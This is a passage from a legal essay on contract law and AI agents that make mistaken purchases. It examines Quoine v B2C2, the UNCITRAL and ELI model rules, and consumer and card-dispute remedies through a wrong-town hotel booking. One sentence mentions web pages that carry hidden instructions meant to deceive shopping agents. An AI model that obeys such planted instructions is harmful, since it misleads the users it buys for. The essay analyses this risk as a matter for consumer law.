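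English law is stricter. The other side must have known of the mistake, which must concern a term of the contract. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer could not hold them to it because the earlier negotiations and trade custom had made the error plain.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about trading programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal took the second requirement from older English decisions. In the case of the racehorse trainer's oats, the farmer had to know that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats, not just that the trainer thought the oats were old. A London court applied the same distinction in 2008 to a settlement over delays to a ship. One side had calculated its claim from the wrong date for the end of unloading, and the other side noticed and kept quiet. The settlement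 stood because the date was not one of its terms.

English law thus protects a better-informed party who says nothing. A buyer who recognises that a supposed copy is an original can generally keep the painting, whereas under German law the seller could often get it back. The user's mistake in the Frankfurt case is the kind that English law can relieve, because the booking names the hotel and so makes the town part of the contract, but he fails because the hotel did not know he was mistaken.

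American law has a further ground for relief. Section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies only when the mistake concerns a basic assumption of the contract and makes the exchange materially worse for the mistaken party. That party can then avoid the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it by its own fault. Avoidance is also possible if enforcement would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, even if the other side suspected nothing. American courts have used this idea to release builders who left a large item out of a bid. Under the German code, avoidance does not depend on how much the mistake harms the party who made it.

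A loss of €380 is hardly unconscionable. The user would have a much better case if the agent had booked 60 rooms instead of one, and the hotel would have had reason to question such an order from a private guest. Section 154 is another obstacle for the user, because it places the risk on a party who knew that his knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. The hotel could argue that this describes anyone who lets an agent buy a non-refundable room unseen.

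### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

These rules assume that somebody on the other side could have noticed something wrong, which was not the case in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and placed these orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords of several systems and forgot to update the program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to exchange bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. No warning appeared because the warning function was off.

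Over the next six days the remaining orders ran out. B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few, so he built in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two other customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April the exchange's software valued their positions against the nearly empty list of orders. It calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The software also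 did not check what the customers could afford, and it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, under which a filled order was "irreversible". One of Quoine's defences was that the trades were invalid because the two customers had believed they were buying at something close to the market price. The trial judge rejected this defence, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed by four to one.

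### What the programmer knew

The majority's first reason was that there had been no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked exactly as designed, and the prices were the result. The customers had instead been wrong to assume that the exchange would work properly. In the majority's view, it was as if Quoine, without B2C2's involvement, had told its customers a falsehood that led them to accept B2C2's offer.

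That might have been enough to decide the case, but Singapore law also includes equity, a body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. Equity has a more flexible doctrine of mistake, which lets a court set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake, even if it didn't, and also behaved unconscionably. The majority left open whether this doctrine requires a mistake about a term, so it also considered what B2C2 knew.

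Since nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, the majority looked to the person who wrote the program. Both programs were deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same output, so whatever the program did could be traced back to a decision by its programmer. The test has two parts:

1. When writing the program, did the programmer know, or should he have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer?
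2. Was he acting to take advantage of such a mistake?

What people learn after the program is written also counts, up to the moment of the contract. A trader who discovers that a counterparty's system has failed, and leaves his own program running to profit from it, cannot defend himself by saying he wrote the program before the failure. This partly answers the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority added that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details.

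Boonen passed this test. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at his fallback price, and he had not considered customers who trade with borrowed money. He had lowered the price from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

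It is a little odd that Boonen benefited from not having thought about the matter in detail. A more careful programmer might have asked himself who would ever pay 10 bitcoin for an ether, and concluded that only someone whose system had broken down would. The words "should have known" reduce this problem, but the majority held that they did not cover Boonen either, because he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

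### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, but he would still have let Quoine reverse the trades in equity. In his view, the court should consider what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He held that the trades should not stand if the only possible explanation was a fundamental error.

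Lord Mance had good evidence of how a trader would react. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 sent Quoine an e-mail with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". He took this as proof that a person watching the trades would have recognised the error at once. The majority considered the e-mail irrelevant to what B2C2 had known during the trades, and thought that, if anything, it showed that Boonen had not planned to exploit such a failure.

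The majority rejected Lord Mance's approach as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without anyone looking at a contract before it was made and had not reserved a right to review it afterwards. Lord Mance replied that people who use computers do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He also gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

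His view is more persuasive when the price is absurd and the other side has lost nothing by relying on it. The second condition matters because B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales should have prevented the reversal, but in another case similar sales might prevent one. His test would also be much harder to apply to a price twice the market rate than to one 250 times that rate.

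In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou conclude that the doctrine of mistake could not resolve the dispute, and look instead to statutory rules on unconscionable conduct. Those rules might apply to a firm that exploits a broken system, but they would not help the user in Frankfurt, because the hotel did nothing wrong.

Neither the majority's test in *Quoine* nor Lord Mance's would release the user from the booking. Many people book rooms in Frankfurt (Oder) because they want to go there, so whoever programmed the hotel's booking system had no reason to think that only a confused guest would accept. Even if the hotel knew from experience that a few guests confuse the two towns whenever there is a fair in Frankfurt am Main, it could not tell which bookings were mistakes. A reasonable hotelier who looked at this form would have seen an ordinary booking at an ordinary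 price. Lord Mance's test has to be limited to circumstances that the counterparty could in principle have seen. Even if anyone who also saw the user's instruction would have recognised the error, a court could not take that into account without making every private misunderstanding a ground for withdrawal.

### Whose knowledge counts when a language model makes the contract?

Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin, but nobody can do the same for a price that a language model reached during a negotiation. The legal blogger profhoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, regards *Quoine* as a relatively easy case because a court could check the programmer's knowledge against the software. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a gap in Singapore law when a party contracts through a non-deterministic system with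 no human involved at the time.

Suppose the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) also sells its rooms through a language-model agent. The user's agent mentions the trade fair. The hotel's agent searches the local calendar, finds no fair and sells the room anyway, because the manager has told it to fill the hotel. Neither the manager nor the engineers who trained the model know anything about this guest. Under the majority's rule the booking probably stands, although a receptionist with the same information would have asked the guest whether he had the right town.

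One alternative is to look at what the person or firm using the agent actually knew. This would be simple and would fit the rule that an agent's actions count as its user's. But people use agents to avoid having to follow each transaction, so they can nearly always say truthfully that they knew nothing. In discussing trading programs, Low and Mik warned that a firm could then escape the rules on mistake entirely by automating its sales.

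A court could also look at what the provider knew. A provider may know from its tests that its model sometimes sells rooms to confused guests without knowing that a particular guest was confused. If that general knowledge counted, a counterparty could challenge almost any contract the model had made. The provider's knowledge should matter when it built the system to exploit mistakes, for example by training a sales agent to close quickly whenever a customer seems confused about the location. The majority's test works well in that case because someone designed the system to take advantage of customers. It would be natural to hold that design against a hotel that chose the product for that feature, but less so against a hotel that didn't know about it.

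The most promising alternative is to treat the hotel as knowing what its agent detected. The law already treats companies as knowing much of what their employees learn at work, even if no director has heard of it. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a paper on criminal law, Ashton (2021) points out that a court with access to an algorithm can examine its predictions, but cannot examine a defendant's mind in the same way. He adds that some algorithms never make an explicit prediction, so the court may have nothing to examine.

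In the example, the log would show a search for a fair that returned nothing. The same approach would help a hotel whose guest has the better agent. If a hotel offers a room for €18 instead of €180, and the guest's agent notes before booking that the price looks like an error, the guest should not be able to hold the hotel to that price by arguing that he was asleep at the time.

This rule would reward firms for using agents that notice little or keep no logs. Singapore's courts already treat a person who deliberately ignores the obvious as having actual knowledge, and they could extend this treatment to a firm that tells its agent to ignore signs of confusion. It would also be sensible to add an objective standard that treats a firm as knowing what a careful employee would have noticed in the messages its agent received. The Bundesgerichtshof took much the same approach when it interpreted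 the booking for "Mr. Noch unbekannt".

A user may also lose because their own agent worked as designed. In *I, Contract*, Giancaspro (2023) distinguishes an automated contract's errors from decisions that its programming allows but nobody expected or wanted. His example of such a decision is a coffee machine that orders more pods than its owner asked for because winter is coming. He concludes that the doctrine of mistake will mostly not help the owner in American, English or Australian law, because the machine has worked as designed. If a court took the same view of the Frankfurt agent, the user would lose before the court considered what the hotel knew. A court can avoid this result by comparing the booking with the instruction item by item, because the user had specified the town.

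### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a rule made for such surprises. Under article 7, an action by an automated system belongs to the person using it even if the outcome was unexpected, and that person normally bears the risk. Article 8 makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions are met:

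1. The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, the first condition depends on what a party could reasonably have expected of the particular action at the time, not on what the party actually expected. The type of transaction, trade customs and information about the system can all matter, although the guide notes that a party may not readily understand this information. If both conditions are met, the other side cannot claim that a contract exists, that it contains the surprising term or that the user has broken it.

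The article is optional, and the drafters put it in square brackets. They assumed existing law could deal with unexpected results, and some feared that a special rule would interfere with national concepts of contract and with trade customs. Others thought it would be useful in countries whose law had gaps. The article is also an exception to UNCITRAL's usual policy that the same law should apply whether people contract on paper or by computer.

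The article covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, which is the typical problem with AI. It also covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It excludes human input errors, such as a typo on an order form, which an earlier United Nations convention covers. A user who types May instead of March therefore gets no help from the article. He would probably fail the first condition too, since anyone who types May should expect a booking for May.

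In the Frankfurt case, the user has a fair argument on the first condition. The hotel will say that everybody knows agents make mistakes, but the guide refers to the particular action, not to mistakes in general. A person who mentions the trade fair need not expect a room on the Polish border. He fails the second condition because the hotel saw nothing unusual. Both conditions would probably have been met if the agent had written "close to the trade fair, please" on the form.

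Article 8 might not have settled *Quoine*. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 "could reasonably be expected to have known" this depends on whether one imagines a trader watching the screen at midnight or accepts that nobody was watching. The guide refers to a reasonable person in the same situation, which is compatible with both the majority's reading and Lord Mance's.

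### The European model rules for consumers

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* propose legislation on AI systems that shop for consumers. The Institute is an association of lawyers, and its rules have no force unless a legislator adopts them. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the Institute's report on the launch of the rules. The report describes this limit as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach.

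The user in Frankfurt may not be a consumer, since people often visit trade fairs for work. If he is a private visitor, article 22 would help him considerably. Nobody who asks for a room near a fair reasonably expects an assistant to book one that is hundreds of kilometres away. According to the Institute's summary, the test concerns the assistant's behaviour, so he could escape the booking even though the hotel had no way of noticing the error.

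Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns at the launch about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The Frankfurt case supports her. The hotel did not choose the assistant and could not inspect it, and it may have turned away another guest. If it did, German law would at least give it €150. Under a rule that simply does not attribute the booking to the consumer, the hotel has no obvious claim against him. The model rules on suppliers' liability to third parties might fill this gap, but Tang thought some of the liability provisions could be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation.

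The best defence of article 22 is that consumers can't judge an assistant's reliability either, and that a hotel can spread the cost of an occasional cancelled booking over all its guests. This is a reason to protect consumers from large losses, but it doesn't justify making a small hotel pay for an error made by somebody else's software. A consumer who had to pay the hotel's reliance loss, and could then recover it from the supplier, would be nearly as well protected.

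### Draft terms for businesses

Businesses need not wait for legislation, because they can settle these questions in a framework contract or accept the rules of a platform. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, have drafted terms for this purpose in a joint project of the Institute and UNCITRAL. Their text of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies had not approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

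- **Definition A:** an action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system.
- **Definition B:** an action that the parties could not reasonably expect in the particular case, given the nature of the system and the purposes for which they may use it.
- **Definition C:** an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user has set in accordance with the contract.

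Suppose the user is a firm sending an employee to the fair, and both the firm and the hotel have accepted a booking platform's rules based on this draft. Under definition A the booking is not unexpected, because the platform is for booking hotel rooms and the agent booked one. Under definition B the result is unclear, because the firm will say that no sensible system confuses the two towns, and the hotel will say that language models are known to do such things. Definition C suits the firm best, provided that "for the trade fair" counts as an objective the firm has set. If only the platform's settings for dates and price count, the agent complied with all of them.

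The parties then choose who bears the effects of an unexpected outcome. All four options start from the rule that the party using the system bears them.

| Option | Effect of an unexpected outcome | The Frankfurt booking, if it was unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user is not bound. | The firm owes nothing, even if it never tells the hotel. |
| B | The user can object and must notify the other side promptly. Both then review the action and may agree that it does not bind him. | The hotel can refuse, and the firm then owes €380. |
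| C | The user is not bound but can choose to accept the action. He must give prompt notice either way. | The firm can reject the room, or keep it if the employee can use it after all. |
| D | The user is not bound if he promptly says so. Otherwise he is. | The firm escapes if it reports the mistake promptly. |

Option B has its own test of what the user could reasonably have expected, so it also works in a contract without a definition. But it gives the firm little more than a right to ask. A hotel with many regular business guests might agree out of goodwill, while one with many empty rooms has strong reason to refuse. Option A favors the firm and leaves the hotel holding a room for a guest who won't come.

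If the firm says nothing, option D binds it. Option C requires notice but doesn't state what happens if none arrives, so the hotel could not know whether it has a guest. Option D is therefore the better choice, although the parties should specify when the time for notice begins, because the firm may discover the mistake only on the day of travel, weeks after the confirmation reached its inbox.

None of the three definitions or four options depends on what the hotel knew. The draft is meant to reflect the Model Law, yet it drops the second condition of article 8, which protects a counterparty that had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. The omission matters most with definition C, where the hotel's rights depend on objectives it cannot see. A hotel that receives such terms could ask for the missing condition to be added, or for compensation when it has turned another guest away.

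## What can a consumer recover today?

Under the rules on mistake, the user has to prove something, such as what he meant when he typed the instruction or what the hotel should have noticed. Consumers also have remedies that require no such proof. Some let a shopper undo an order because the website gave no chance to check it, and others let a shopper undo it without giving a reason. A cardholder can also ask a bank to reverse a payment. All of these remedies are hard to apply to a purchase that was, in Wagman's words, "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The Frankfurt room is such a purchase, since the agent had permission to pay and the hotel has the room ready. Most of these remedies protect only consumers, so we assume that the user is not visiting the fair for work.

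### Errors that nobody had a chance to correct

The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule for slips on websites. Under § 10, an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", such as a shop's ordering system, can avoid the effect of the order if four conditions are met:

1. The system gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
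2. On learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and tells the other side that he did not intend to be bound.
3. He takes reasonable steps to return what he received, or to destroy it if the other side asks him to.
4. He has not used it or benefited from it.

The typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no review page. She can send the goods back without paying the reliance loss that a German buyer would owe, and the shop can't exclude this right in its terms.

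It is less clear whether § 10 helps someone whose own agent made the error. FPF's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by a Washington privacy think tank, generously reads it to let individuals avoid their agents' purchases if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. There are good arguments for this reading. If the law holds a user to a purchase because his agent's acts count as his own, it is odd not to count the agent's errors as his too when he wants to get out of it. He also has even less chance of catching an error than the shopper without a review page, because he isn't looking at any page.

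The wording of section 10 is against him, however. It requires an error made by the individual, and the drafters classify an error by an electronic agent as a system error in their official comment. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the ordinary law of mistake applies to system errors. The opportunity to correct the error also has to come from the other side's system, and the hotel's website probably showed a summary with the full address before the final click. If the agent is only the user's tool, as the generous view assumes, then the user had an opportunity to correct the error and did not use it.

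A supporter could reply that "another person" means the provider, since the user dealt with the provider's agent and it never asked him to confirm. This argument is strongest for a user who types May instead of March, because that error is his own. But the notice and the returned goods must go to whoever received the order, which is the hotel. It would be strange if the hotel lost its booking because a company it had never heard of left out a confirmation screen.

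The narrow reading is therefore the better one. Under it, the Frankfurt user would have to rely on the American law of mistake, and he would be unlikely to succeed. Under the generous reading, he could cancel the room without paying if he reported the error promptly and never slept there. Providers can't be sure which reading a court will choose. FPF reports that they use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and it cites the risk under § 10 as one reason many agents still don't operate entirely on their own.

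### Fourteen days to change one's mind

The European Union gives consumers a much simpler remedy. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys at a distance, such as online or by telephone, can normally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and when the contract is made for services. If the seller doesn't tell the consumer about this right, the period can last up to a year longer.

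Suppose an agent orders running shoes in size 44 for a user who asked for size 42. The user can withdraw from the purchase without showing that the agent made a mistake. He notifies the shop, returns the shoes and gets back the price and the standard delivery charge. He usually pays the return postage, and he must compensate the shop for any loss in value if he has run in them. For ordinary goods, this right makes most of the debate about tools and messengers unnecessary. Since June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an agent could presumably use to withdraw from a mistaken order.

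Assistants like Instinct's mostly make bookings and purchases that the right of withdrawal does not cover. It does not cover the room in Frankfurt (Oder), because Article 16 of the directive excludes accommodation for a specific date or period, unless it is for residential purposes. The article also excludes car rental, catering and leisure services on fixed dates, and § 312g of the German Civil Code has the same exception. Passenger transport is outside most of the directive, so the family whose agent booked flights for the wrong weekend can't withdraw either, nor does the right cover groceries that spoil quickly.

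According to the directive's preamble, the exception exists because the business sets aside capacity that it may find hard to fill if the customer withdraws. As with reliance loss, this argument is weak if the hotel was half empty. To help users of agents, legislators could allow a very short withdrawal period, perhaps a day, when the stay is still weeks away. But people who had simply found a cheaper room could also use this right, unless the law still required them to prove a mistake.

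The directive may give the Frankfurt user one more way to recover the money. If an online order obliges the consumer to pay, the button that places it must make this clear, with the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally plain. If it doesn't, the consumer is not bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a hotel sought €2,240 from a man who had reserved four double rooms on Booking.com and never turned up. The button was labelled "complete booking" in German, and the European Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. It left the German court to decide whether ordinary usage necessarily links those words with a duty to pay.

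The rule is meant to warn a human being, so it is unclear how it applies when software presses the button. A hotel with a properly labelled button will argue that it complied with the directive, and a court would probably agree, since the hotel can't know who is clicking. The user has a better argument if the agent ordered through a data connection with no button, because no one asked him to acknowledge that he would have to pay. But he told the agent to book a room for up to €400, so he almost certainly knew that he would.

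### Japanese rules for clicks and smart speakers

Under Japan's general law of mistake, article 95 of the Civil Code, a person can rescind a declaration because of an important mistake if he did not intend what he declared or was wrong about circumstances on which he based it. A mistake about circumstances counts only if he had indicated that they were the basis of the transaction. A person who was grossly negligent normally loses the right to rescind, unless the other side knew of the mistake, was grossly negligent in not noticing it, or was making the same mistake.

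The last condition is a serious risk for users of agents, because a hotel may argue that a user who didn't check a purchase was grossly negligent. A 2001 statute on consumers' electronic contracts bars this objection when a consumer clicks without wanting to order anything, or orders something other than what he intended. The business can still raise the objection if it showed him a confirmation screen, or if he had declared that he didn't need one.

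The statute was written for a person following steps that the business has set up on a screen. An agent that fills in the hotel's form in a browser follows those steps, but the user, whose intention the confirmation request is supposed to check, never sees the request. If the agent's click counts as the user's, the hotel has asked for confirmation and received it. The user may have told the agent not to bother him with questions, but that instruction is not a waiver towards the hotel, which never received it. The statute doesn't cover a telephone booking because there is no screen.

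Japan's economy ministry considered smart speakers in its guidelines on electronic commerce, which do not bind courts. If the device reacts to speech that nobody meant as an order, the owner has not declared an intention to buy, so there is no contract. If the owner wants to order and misspeaks, the rules on mistake apply. An order is harder to classify if the device recognizes the words incorrectly, because the owner did want to buy something.

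The ministry's first case resembles the flight that Instinct's agent reportedly cancelled after the user only asked a question. A question is not an order, so on this approach the user cancelled nothing. This is simpler than the German test of what he could have foreseen. But a smart speaker is often part of the seller's own ordering system, so it seems fair that the seller should bear the risk of the device misunderstanding a customer. That reasoning seems weaker for the airline, which had no part in choosing Instinct's agent and received what looked like a clear cancellation.

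### Why a card dispute rarely fits

A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment has strong legal protection. In the United States, federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. In the European Union, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the cardholder loses at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

Most of this protection disappears once the user has given the agent his card. American law defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The official commentary on the federal debit card rules is stricter. A consumer who gives his card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, until he tells the bank that the person may no longer use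 it. Software is not a person, so the comparison isn't exact, but a bank will want to use it. If the same rule applied to agents, the man in Los Angeles would be liable even for the reported $200 restaurant fee if he had given the agent his debit card.

A consumer who authorised a payment can still win a dispute if the seller failed to deliver, or delivered something defective or different from its description. Card networks reverse such payments through a procedure called a chargeback. Under American law, a charge for goods or services not delivered as agreed is also a billing error, which the consumer must report in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Credit card holders can sometimes raise their complaints about the seller against the bank as well, though with no more rights than they have against the seller. This generally applies only to purchases of more than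 $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of their address.

A misreading does not fit neatly into either kind of dispute. If the Frankfurt user reports the payment as unauthorised, the bank will answer that he gave the agent his card for this sort of purchase. If he complains that the room was not what he ordered, the hotel will produce a form that names the hotel and the nights. If the hotel had advertised itself as five minutes from the Frankfurt fair, he could dispute the payment on the ground that the room did not match its description. A false address in someone else's directory would not help him, because the hotel did not write it.

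One rule in European law comes closer to the problem. It lets a payer claim a refund of an authorised card payment within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. This helps a user whose agent approves an open-ended hotel bill that turns out to be very high, but not a user who expected to pay up to €400 and was charged €380 for a hotel in the wrong town, because the rule only covers unexpectedly high amounts.

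### What ChatGPT Wallet changes

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet avoids part of the difficulty by asking the user first. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. For now, the service is open only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible American card.

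OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves "existing card rewards and protections for eligible disputes". *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the company's announcement, gives a defective item as the example of such a dispute. Merchants keep control of returns and customer service. The wallet therefore leaves users with the dispute rights they already had and adds no remedy for a purchase that the agent misunderstood.

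The approval also creates a record of the purchase the user authorised, according to Newsroom America. With such a record, a claim that the payment was unauthorised is very unlikely to succeed. The generous reading of § 10 no longer helps either, because the user had a chance to correct the error. A German user might still avoid the contract if he had a definite but wrong idea of what he was approving.

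Much then depends on what the approval screen shows. A user who sees only "Hotel, 2 nights, €380" can't tell that the town is wrong. If the screen clearly shows "Frankfurt (Oder)", most people who know where the fair is will probably notice the mistake. A court should give the approval weight only for details the user could see, much as it would for a signature on a page with the important line covered up.

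Wagman expects agents to stop needing approval for every purchase and thinks they should, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". Once users approve an instruction in advance instead of each purchase, the record will change, perhaps to a mandate, which is a signed record of what the user allowed. A mandate that mentions the trade fair would show that the agent had departed from its instruction. That would help the user against the provider, but much less against the bank, which only has to decide whether the user authorised the payment.

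### What providers disclaim

If the hotel and the bank both refuse, the user can ask the provider for the money, but its terms usually make this difficult. According to FPF, providers disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and outside merchants. Their reasoning is that the user bought from the merchant and the provider only supplied a tool. Amazon's "Buy For Me", for instance, passes the customer's payment details and address to another shop, which sells the goods.

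General limits on liability also apply. In its December 2024 terms of use for American consumers, OpenAI offered the service "as is" and told users to check its output before relying on it. It capped its total liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under such terms, a user with a free account could recover at most $100 from OpenAI for a €380 room, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable. The instruction to check the output is also hard to follow when the output is a completed purchase.

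These terms bind only the user and the provider, so they can't take away the user's right to return the running shoes. They also can't override § 10 of the American act, because the act forbids it. FPF adds that American courts may refuse to enforce disclaimers that put all responsibility on the user if they find them unconscionable. But a consumer is unlikely to go to court over €380.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

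European lawmakers now have a chance to add a remedy. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on unfair commercial practices towards consumers. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, keeping its substance and adding rules for digital markets. According to the Commission's summary, the new rules cover areas such as dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users), influencer marketing, addictive design and fairness in contracts.

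The proposal also deals with AI agents, although that summary doesn't list them separately. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, includes "AI agents acting on people's behalf" among the problems the proposal tackles, and thinks the rules on agents deserve a separate analysis. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal can give consumers a high level of protection when agents are involved.

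EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice and give consumers the existing remedies for such practices. Under the present directive, these include compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or the end of the contract. These remedies would still apply only if a trader had behaved unfairly. A hotel that published its true address has not behaved unfairly, and a provider whose model confuses two towns has not clearly done so either, unless it advertised the agent as more reliable than it was.

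The proposal could be more useful against hotels that trick agents. Its article 10 would prohibit online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A page with hidden instructions for AI agents deceives software, not the consumer directly, but this should matter no more here than it does under the German rule on fraud.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, called on lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, reports that the law professor Christoph Busch wanted the Digital Fairness Act to cover agents explicitly, so that consumer law would work when machines carry out transactions. The present directive leaves contract validity to national law. If the new regulation does the same,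 a court in Frankfurt (Oder) would still begin with the German Civil Code.

The proposal will not help anyone who books a room soon. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

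## Who should bear the loss?

CERRE's paper on AI agents observes that European consumer law gives little specific guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the trader should divide the risk of an agent's unexpected purchase. Courts can stretch the old rules to cover such purchases, but they first need to decide what result would be right. The agent cannot pay, because it owns nothing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) adds that, under American law, software can spend money from a wallet but cannot be legally responsible for it. That leaves the user, the hotel and the provider to bear the loss.

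### Four principles that disagree

Consent explains well why people owe what they promised, but it is less useful for dividing a loss that nobody chose. A supporter of will theory, which bases contracts on consent, would say that nobody should have to keep a bargain he did not agree to. The user never agreed to a room in Frankfurt (Oder), so he would not have to pay for it. But the hotel, which would be left with an empty room, did not agree to lose a guest either.

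Someone who cares more about reliance would say that the hotel trusted a clear booking form, so it should be no worse off than if the form had never arrived. This roughly determines how much the hotel should receive, but not whether the user or the provider should pay.

Many people also feel that whoever benefits from a risky tool should bear its risks, but the user is not the only one who benefits. He saved an evening of comparing hotels, so on this view he should accept an occasional wrong booking. The provider also earns a subscription fee, and the hotel fills a room without paying anyone to answer the telephone. Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, notes that a good human agent likewise lowers the cost of dealing for both sides, who share the saving through the price. He therefore thinks control is a better guide than benefit to whose agent someone is.

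The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. A court can't undo the wrong booking, but the rule it applies affects what people do before the next one. Rasmusen applied this idea to human agents who make contracts that their principals don't want. He set aside claims against the agent, who is usually too poor to pay or hard to sue, and asked whether the principal or the other party could have prevented the mistake at lower cost. Software can never pay, so that part of his reasoning always holds for AI agents. But his model doesn't include a provider, who may have more control over an AI agent than anyone else.

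### What three precautions cost

Invented numbers make Calabresi's principle easier to judge. Suppose agents misread 2 per cent of hotel bookings, and each misreading causes a social loss of €150, including the value of a room another guest could have used and the time people spend sorting out the mistake. The expected loss is €3.00 per booking. Any one of three precautions would catch every misreading.

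| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per booking | Cost per 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Checks a summary of the booking | €0.50 | €500 |
| Hotel | Asks each guest to confirm the city | €0.30 | €300 |
| Provider | Shows the full address before payment | €0.05 | €50 |
| Nobody | None | €3.00 in losses | €3,000 in losses |

Only the provider should take precautions, because it can prevent the error most cheaply. If it bears the loss, it will spend 5 cents per booking to avoid losing €3.00. The hotel would have to spend 30 cents for the same result, and the user 50 cents. Making the user bear the loss instead of the provider wastes 45 cents per booking, whereas having no precaution at all wastes €2.95. It is therefore much more important for legislators to give someone who can prevent the error a reason to do so than to identify the cheapest avoider exactly.

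The law's choice of who bears the loss would hardly matter if the user, the hotel and the provider could bargain easily. A hotel that bore the loss would pay the provider a few cents to show the address. But the hotel has no contract with the provider and may not know which provider a guest uses. The hotel and the user could in theory agree on a different rule, but Rasmusen points out that the error-prone agent would have to negotiate that agreement too.

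### When somebody else should act

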